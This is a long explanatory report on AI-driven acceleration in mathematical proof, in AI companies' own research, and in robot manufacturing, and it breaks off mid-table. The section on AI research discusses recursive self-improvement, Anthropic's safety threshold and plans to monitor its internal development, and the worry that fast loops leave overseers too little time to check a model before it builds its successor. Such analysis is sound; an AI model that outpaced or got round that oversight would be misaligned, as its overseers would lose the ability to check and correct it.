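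The 722 manuscripts are the least settled. Only about 42% of their main results had a Lean proof soon after the release, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three papers because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised fourteen more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Reports disagreed about how far outsiders had vouched for the rest. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said OpenAI's mathematical advisory group had confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia reported that the group had not endorsed them.

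The Yang–Mills proof shows how experts can accept a result without fully understanding its proof. OpenAI chose five physicists, who checked that the Lean statement, at the end of about a million lines of code, matched the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, which OpenAI had still not shared with anyone else. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result matters. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work.

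### The refereeing load

How long would it take to referee 722 manuscripts? The following figures are assumptions, apart from the 722. Each manuscript gets two referees, and each referee spends 50 hours on it. Five hundred mathematicians are qualified and willing, and each gives four hours a week. The time to clear the pile is then

$$T = \frac{722 \times 2 \times 50}{500 \times 4} \approx 36 \text{ weeks}.$$

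A Lean proof shortens refereeing because the referee has to check only the statement and its definitions. If that takes five hours instead of 50 (another assumption), the total workload depends on how many of the manuscripts come with a Lean proof.

| Share of manuscripts with a Lean proof | Referee hours | Weeks to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72,200 | 36 |
| 42% | 44,900 | 22 |
| All | 7,220 | 4 |

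The average result took the model about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so companies could repeat the release often. Suppose one of them published 722 manuscripts every month, or about 167 a week. Without Lean, the 500 referees could review 20 a week, and the backlog would grow by nearly 150 each week. If every manuscript had a Lean proof, they could review 200 a week and keep up.

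The least realistic assumption is that any of the 500 can referee any paper. One manuscript claims to settle a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s, and probably few people can judge it. The calculation also covers only correctness, so after five hours a referee would know that a theorem was true but have little idea why.

### Proofs that no one can survey

Mathematicians have argued over this gap since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map on a plane. They reduced the problem to nearly two thousand arrangements of regions and had a computer check each one. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it. Nobody could do that with this proof, so he said that accepting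 the theorem meant trusting a computer run much as scientists trust an experiment, and that this changed what "proof" meant.

Thomas Hales faced this problem in practice after he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Hales and his collaborators then spent more than a decade rewriting it in a form that proof assistants could check, and finished in 2014. OpenAI's model took 17 hours to do the corresponding work on Navier–Stokes.

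Lean largely resolves the doubt about reliability, but not the other complaint, which William Thurston, a winner of the Fields Medal, made in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought people were uneasy about the four-colour proof mainly because they wanted to understand the theorem, not because they doubted it was true. He saw human understanding as the purpose of mathematics. He had seen the effect of neglecting it as a young man, when he proved so many theorems about foliations, a way of slicing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the field and advised students to stay away. His theorems were right, but they didn't give people the way of thinking they wanted. In his later work on geometry, he put more effort into explaining the background, and many others joined in.

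Some mathematicians described the Navier–Stokes paper in similar terms. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans," though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, takes up Thurston's point in *If math is more than proof* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog. He argues that proofs earned credit because they were a sign of human understanding, and that they are a worse sign once machines can produce them without that understanding. He suggests also giving academic credit for a new and convincing "motivated explanation."

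The Riemann proof is harder to follow than its predecessors in one respect. Appel and Haken understood their strategy and used the computer only to check cases, but Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of his argument. He credits Claude with the decisive idea, which is to adapt a method that works for a related problem about curves, using a long chain of transformations called theta lifts.

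Since then the proof has become shorter. One team compressed the 17 million lines to about 76,000, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. At ten seconds a line, that is about five weeks of reading instead of 24 years. (Many outlets also reported that a prose version ran to 250,000 pages. The figure is unreliable, since Alpöge later apologised for a joke about it.)

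On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes. She takes a weighted sum over prime numbers and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She shows that if the average of these samples stays below a bound that grows roughly like *T*², the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a single zero off the critical line would make the sum swing upwards enough to push the average above the bound. The note doesn't prove that the average stays below the bound, which is the most difficult part, so the reader still has to rely on the Lean code for that.

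One of OpenAI's October papers used 49 pages to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says he has reduced the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) cited OpenAI's work and proved a much weaker bound, with 599/600 in place of 7/8. So some of the length of machine proofs comes from how the machines write. People can remove it, but they are doing so one result at a time.

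Ted Chiang imagined this kind of work in *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a short story that *Nature* published in 2000. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. All the new science comes from "metahumans", people enhanced before birth, who share their findings in a form that ordinary brains cannot take in. Human scientists translate what they can and take apart metahuman devices to learn how they work. Rewriting Lean code for human readers is a similar job, but Chiang's scientists get little help with it. Holtz wrote her note with ChatGPT's help, so people may be able to use machines to explain what other machines have found. It is less clear whether people can catch mistakes in those explanations, because Lean checks only proofs.

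### Who finds the ideas and who sets the pace

Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) take up the comparison and ask whether machines are about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say they have solved chess and Go. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the November proof to AlphaGo's move 37.

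People still contributed to the best results. Alpöge chose the direction of the Riemann project, although he says that Claude often "outpaced" him. Nobody has tested whether Claude would have found the proof without him, so it is unclear how much he added. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The Navier–Stokes run needed much less human direction, but OpenAI began it after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about his approach than it admitted, but the company denies this.

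Chess players kept a place for themselves by banning engines from their tournaments. Mathematicians would find it hard to do the same, because a theorem proved by a machine is still proved. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and had shown it to colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement, which led him to release it while it still had gaps. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November, and even if it is correct, it will be the second proof.

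The effects on how people work may outlast any one race. Tao warned that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now set off a massive AI effort to get there first (quoted in Willison, 2026). He fears that mathematicians will end their centuries-old practice of sharing promising ideas. Publishing has already changed. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted in September that authors use a Lean proof as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they write it up properly.

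Mathematicians have had some influence over how AI companies publish results, but almost none over how fast the companies work. Twenty-five Fields medallists criticised the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians on 11 September, and OpenAI set up its advisory group later that month. The group asked companies to release results promptly and to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. In October OpenAI published estimates of the computing used, but not the prompts or the model's name. The company had also said in advance that the group would not advise on the pace of OpenAI's internal work.

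Clay controls the pace of its own prize. A solution has to be in print for two years and win general acceptance before the institute will consider it. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules come from "a pre-AI era", and the institute had not decided by December whether Alpöge could win, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Waiting carries little risk because a false theorem rarely does harm before somebody finds the error, and authors can withdraw a paper.

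### The enzyme dispute

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen said in the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

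Both accounts could be true. Claude may have started from the group's four years of work and taken a real step that the group had not. Measuring that step would require knowing what the group had already found or suspected, and what it told Claude. Checking the finished result with a kernel can't reveal this, and the quarrel over Navier–Stokes shows that a verified proof doesn't settle who deserves the credit either.

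Results can also be checked faster in pure mathematics than in biology. Once Alpöge had released his code, other people could check it in a couple of days with ordinary computers. Checking a claim about what an enzyme does requires experiments, which slow the work. People therefore have more to contribute in biology for as long as they run the experiments.

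## AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI: how much AI speeds up its own development

AI research also depends on experiments, but they run on computers, so an AI system can start them, monitor them and analyse the results without anyone working in a laboratory. This makes AI companies a likely place for recursive self-improvement to begin. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published figures on how much their models speed up the companies' research, and outside researchers had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's figures.

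Estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development range from a factor of about 1.1 to 12, largely because they measure different things. Anthropic's employees say AI makes them about twelve times as productive. AI assistance speeds up overall AI progress by a much smaller factor, probably less than two.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR staff, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, along with data on computing, headcount, code and spending on agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

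METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic's AECI scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

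The estimate changes with the models and methods that go into it:

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without those models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The 1.7 figure comes from Anthropic's technical document for its model Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's number is higher because it includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

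Results also depend on which tests an index includes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's, but his best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks. Skill at those tasks would help a model do AI research, so the index may be a good guide to the feedback loop but a poorer one to AI progress in general.

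METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra 0.9 in the 1.9-fold rate, AI alone accounts for an acceleration of about 1.7-fold (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Most of this comes from AI helping researchers. METR reports that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

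Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

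METR's team disagreed even with the full evidence. They may have overestimated the acceleration because the index covers tasks with checkable answers, because something other than AI sped up the research, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. They may also have underestimated it, since some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes lagged behind models' practical effects. In the study's favour, the team did not expect a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz.

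### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing or other inputs. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

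In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. It was less sure in the private version, where, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup and it thought a larger one was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

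Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's November study. It had written in its investor prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, and on 10 November it told investors that the company had. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because Anthropic based the second on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

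The estimate's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2, so somebody had to judge whether the threshold had been crossed. The estimate also lags, because progress has to run at double speed for months before a line through past test scores becomes clearly steeper. During those months the company would be working without the precautions that the threshold is meant to trigger. Counting expected models, as Anthropic eventually did, partly makes up for the delay.

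Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In September it reported a share of 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The index measures who does the work, so it can rise quickly without research speeding up nearly as much.

### What agents can do at OpenAI

OpenAI has published less about its overall pace and more about individual tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish research tasks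 on their own. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they can complete roughly a quarter to a third of the time at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so some of the increase may not reflect better performance on the same work.

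AI agents' success depends heavily on the kind of task. The figures below are from OpenAI and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of OpenAI's report.

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
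| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Even so, OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily. By mid-October, more than two thirds of them were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used $23,000 or more.

People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's specialists in safety and in post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour, credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage, had developed some ideas together with the coding agent Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Researchers think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one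 doubted that this advantage would last long. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that AI work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

None of this has clearly doubled OpenAI's rate of progress. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the period since late 2024, and the comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the indexes differ.

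In late November OpenAI published another measure, its base models' perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Perplexity covers only pretraining, and OpenAI made most of its progress during those three years in post-training, so perplexity alone would exaggerate how sharply overall progress accelerated. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the perplexity curve may be a measurement artefact.

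### Naam's objection

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from daily work at AI companies contradicts the best-known forecasts. He says forecasters rely too much on tests that a computer can mark as passed or failed. Such tests require clear-cut tasks, and real research is messier. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the scenario *AI 2027* would predict.

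His choice of 80% is reasonable for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. OpenAI's figures show why. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent gets it right 46% of the time, and the researcher redoes the work by hand whenever the agent fails. If checking the agent's result takes an hour (an assumed figure), the average time per task is

$$1 + 0.54 \times 3 \approx 2.6 \text{ hours},$$

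so the researcher gains about 15%. If checking takes six minutes, the average falls to about 1.7 hours and the gain is about 75%. Agents that write code in minutes therefore save little time while people have to review it carefully.

Naam uses little data from Anthropic because Anthropic has not released the same kind of detail. METR's result applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR says the connection to broader abilities is uncertain. So Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on tests while agents at OpenAI remain unreliable on ordinary research. Naam's data is evidence against using the test scores to measure how much research AI can take over.

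### How a twelvefold gain can produce a doubling

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that is double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If these estimates are right, it is unclear why progress has only doubled.

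Part of the answer is that AI may not help with all of their work. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes half of the work twelve times faster and leaves the other half alone. The first 50 hours shrink to about 4, the other 50 hours stay as they were, and the project takes 54 hours instead of 100. It goes about 1.85 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

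$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if *s* is 12 | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.85 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.2 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 10 |

The 26% is the share of research that Claude led in August. If Claude had done that share instantly and AI had helped with nothing else, research would have gone only about a third faster. The table also shows that the share of work AI can speed up matters much more than how fast AI is. When AI already speeds up half the work twelvefold, making AI infinitely fast adds little, but extending the twelvefold speedup to 90% of the work triples the overall speed.

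The same reasoning applies to code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considered what happens if every piece of useful code needs a fixed amount of planning, testing or discussion. If that other work used to take half of the team's time, instant coding would let the team spend all its time on it and produce at most twice as much useful code. This is Kwa's own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree. If a company's code output rises far more than twofold, either the surrounding work has also sped up or much of the additional code has little value.

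There is some evidence from outside AI companies that AI increases coding activity more than it increases finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study, explains the gap differently. She thinks that a labour gain of about tenfold could be real, and that it takes about that much to double progress:

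1. A model's capability depends on how good the training methods are as well as on the computing used. Suppose better methods and more computing each used to add one unit of progress a year. To get from two units to four without faster growth in computing, methods have to contribute three units, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods already accounted for two thirds of progress, the factor is 2.5. Cotra allows for anything from 2 to 3.
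2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing of their own. If both matter equally and the computing for experiments stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher speed, keeping it up takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

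Both explanations fit a twelvefold gain and a doubling, but they differ on what limits research. In the first calculation, projects are held up until people finish the work that AI can't do. In Cotra's, researchers do ten days of work each day but run short of computing power for their experiments. People are much easier to do without in Cotra's version, because improving their own work would make less difference.

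The evidence so far favours gains smaller than tenfold. METR calls the Slack polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. People in a May survey by METR (2026) reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people in earlier studies had overestimated their gains.

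OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the remaining 60% with agents would do as much as the whole team without them, each person does about 1/0.6, or 1.7, times as much work with agents. That is far below twelve, though reluctance to lose colleagues may have lowered the answers, and the Slack polls were taken at a different company.

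### Whether the loop can keep going

A single doubling of the pace doesn't make an intelligence explosion, because further improvements also become harder to find.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of progress in software is proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where *L* is research labour, by people or AI, and *C* is the computing available for research. Suppose that AI does all the labour, and that each time software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Labour then doubles, but the rate of research rises only by a factor of 2 to the power 0.55, or about 1.46. If the next doubling of efficiency takes less than 1.46 times as much research as the last, it arrives sooner, and the loop accelerates. If it takes more,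 each doubling arrives later than the one before, and the loop slows down. If the company also doubles its research computing each time, the limit rises from 1.46 to 2.

Computing therefore affects both the speed of the loop and how much of the acceleration is credited to AI. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers much faster, the company had good reason to buy them more computing for experiments. Once he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rebut his argument, which is about the computing used to try out ideas. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling the speed of software progress takes about seven times as much labour if research computing stays the same, but only three times as much if the computing triples too.

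Tadepalli's argument is partly about how to divide credit between AI and computing. If Anthropic bought the computing because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still an indirect cause of the resulting progress. In practice, the difference matters most to people who want to slow the loop, because limiting research computing would have a larger effect if Tadepalli is right.

More computing power can't remove every delay, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If testing an idea takes a two-week training run, a company with ten times as many chips can test ten ideas at once, but a researcher who needs one result before designing the next experiment still waits two weeks. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. According to Help Net Security, the increase coincided with wider use of Codex and more available computing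 power, so it is hard to know which caused it.

Better judgement would reduce the number of experiments a company needs, and OpenAI's researchers still think their judgement is better than AI's. If AI acquires this judgement, people lose their main contribution, and the shortage of computing becomes less serious because fewer experiments are wasted. In August, agents at OpenAI still rarely did high-level planning.

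METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing would stop Anthropic's models from improving over the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the details from the published report. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and others have shortened their forecasts since the study. But whether the loop of AI improving AI speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find, and a year of accelerated progress is a short record for estimating that.

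People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, assess the results and decide which systems to develop or deploy. Rodriguez worries that if each model helps produce the next one sooner, they will have less time to make sure a model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor. Outside reviewers face the same problem. At the pace METR estimates, Anthropic made as much progress during METR's eleven weeks there as it used to make in five months, and it finished training at least one new model in that time.

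## Manufacturing: could robots build robots faster than people can follow?

An AI company can run thousands of copies of a new model as soon as training ends. A manufacturer has to build each additional robot, along with the factory, power supply and mines behind it, so AI should change manufacturing more slowly than software. The number of robots in the world's factories grew by 9% in 2025, a rate that would double it about every eight years. Some researchers argue that robots building robots could one day double the number every year, and later every few weeks. They call this an industrial explosion.

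Davidson and Hadshar (2025) made this case in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expect the industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion, because AI can learn office work from existing documents and recordings, while data on physical work is expensive to collect.

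### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

At first, AI systems would direct human workers. People would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains. Workers become about twice as productive, firms become about three times as productive because they are better run, and twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over the office jobs. Together these make a 12-fold gain, which they round to about 10. This stage has no doubling time, because the gain happens once and ends when people can't work more efficiently. The estimate may also count some gains twice, because bad management is one reason workers produce less than they could.

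Next, robots would replace the workers. A network of factories would make all of its own machines, including the ones that make parts for other machines, though no single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how quickly such a network could double.

1. They compare the value of factories and equipment with the value that these produce. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the paper prints billions, which doesn't affect the ratio). At that rate the equipment takes about two years to produce its own value. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
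2. They ask how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do about $240,000 worth of work. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. New factories take one to two years to build, however, which pushes the estimate up to between one and two years. Free AI labour in design and management brings it back down to about one.

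The main text therefore gives an initial doubling time of about a year, though an appendix ends on "a few years".

The doubling time would then shrink, because robots become cheaper to make as factories gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, with three being typical of the economy as a whole. At three, if the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each, and so on, so ten doublings would take just under five and a half years.

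Finally, much smaller machines would take over, because small things are faster to build. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that these machines could double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This comparison understates how much the machines would have to do. A fruit fly eats food that other organisms have made and produces only more flies, while a machine economy would have to mine and refine its own materials and make every kind of machine it needs.

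They also extrapolate the fall in costs from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, the number that could run on 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth. Depending on how quickly costs fall, the doubling time ends up at a few days, a few hours or less than a second. Since nothing could build a robot in under a second, the extrapolation only weakly supports the shorter times.

### An economy that reinvests everything

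Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, did a more detailed calculation in *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* (2026). He started from US government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He added the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and replaced all the workers with robots and computers. He then worked out how fast this economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made, using a method developed by von Neumann. For an economy with only one industry, the growth rate is

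$$g = \frac{1 - a - d}{k}$$

where *a* is the share of output used up as materials, *d* is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and *k* is the value of equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output. If *a* is 0.4, *d* is 0.1 and *k* is 1 (invented numbers), *g* is 0.5 a year and the economy doubles in about 1.4 years. Real economies grow much more slowly because people consume most of the output, and because extra factories are useless without extra workers.

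Binder gets a doubling time of nine months when he includes all 398 industries, allows for construction delays and poorer ores, and assumes every plant runs day and night. The doubling time is 1.2 years if plants run at the rate they could reach in an emergency. If people consume part of the output, the two figures rise to 1.2 and 2.2 years. His later article *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* allows for cheaper buildings and different production methods, and gives four to eight months.

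These results agree well with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first of their methods, and Davidson commented on Binder's work. Both estimates also assume AI can already do every physical job in the supply chain. Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he concedes they may be right.

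Even with full automation, growth would start slowly. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) projects that electricity generation would take about four years to double, because today's economy makes few of the machine tools needed. The next doubling would take two years.

### Robots in 2026

About five million industrial robots were working in factories in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Most are programmable arms that repeat a few movements. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. That growth, about 7% a year from 2026, is steady rather than explosive. But a single country can grow much faster than the world average. China's stock doubled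 from one million robots in 2021 to two million in 2024, according to Xinhua (2025).

The Japanese company FANUC already uses robots to build robots at its complex near Mount Fuji. In the early 2000s it said that its robots there built about fifty others a day and could run for up to 30 days without supervision. Engineers call this a "lights-out" factory, because machines don't need lighting. Robots and machine tools cut the parts, move them and do much of the assembly, while people design the robots and production lines and maintain and repair the machines. The figures are dated and self-reported, and they cover only FANUC's own production, which depends on other companies for steel, chips and electricity. Davidson and Hadshar's loop would require the same level of automation in all of those industries.

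General-purpose robots are meant to fill the gaps, and humanoids get the most attention because they could use tools and buildings designed for people. The federation counted humanoids for the first time in 2026 and found that about 7,000 had been sold in 2025. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that many were not doing productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to collect data for training AI. Carmakers were testing a handful or a few dozen in each plant, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The same article gives Bank of America's estimate of 90,000 shipments in 2026, about thirteen times the 2025 figure if the bank counts the same kinds of robot.

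Sales are a poor guide to what the robots can do. Under the International Federation of Robotics' definition, a humanoid must operate autonomously, but the federation's press release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), acknowledges that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely. Binder notes that AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* points out that humanoids would have to match the speed, energy use and maintenance costs of ordinary automation to replace it.

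Humanoids don't yet have a mature supply chain either. Elon Musk has said that almost every part of Tesla's Optimus is new and has no existing suppliers, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian article based on Euronews. A robot can't help build another until somebody has worked out how to mass-produce its parts.

### Ten doublings

Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so five million robots become 5.12 billion, or about five robots for every eight people alive today.

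Factories around the world have 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, and South Korea's have 1,066, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). Raising the world average to South Korea's level would take a little less than three doublings of the number of robots, and South Korean factories still employ about nine people for every robot. After about six doublings, there would be one robot for every person who now works in manufacturing.

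The table shows what all ten would require. The figures for electricity and computing per robot come from Binder, who assumes humanoid robots whose AI runs in a data centre. The weights and floor space are assumptions.

| | Per robot | For 5.12 billion robots | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
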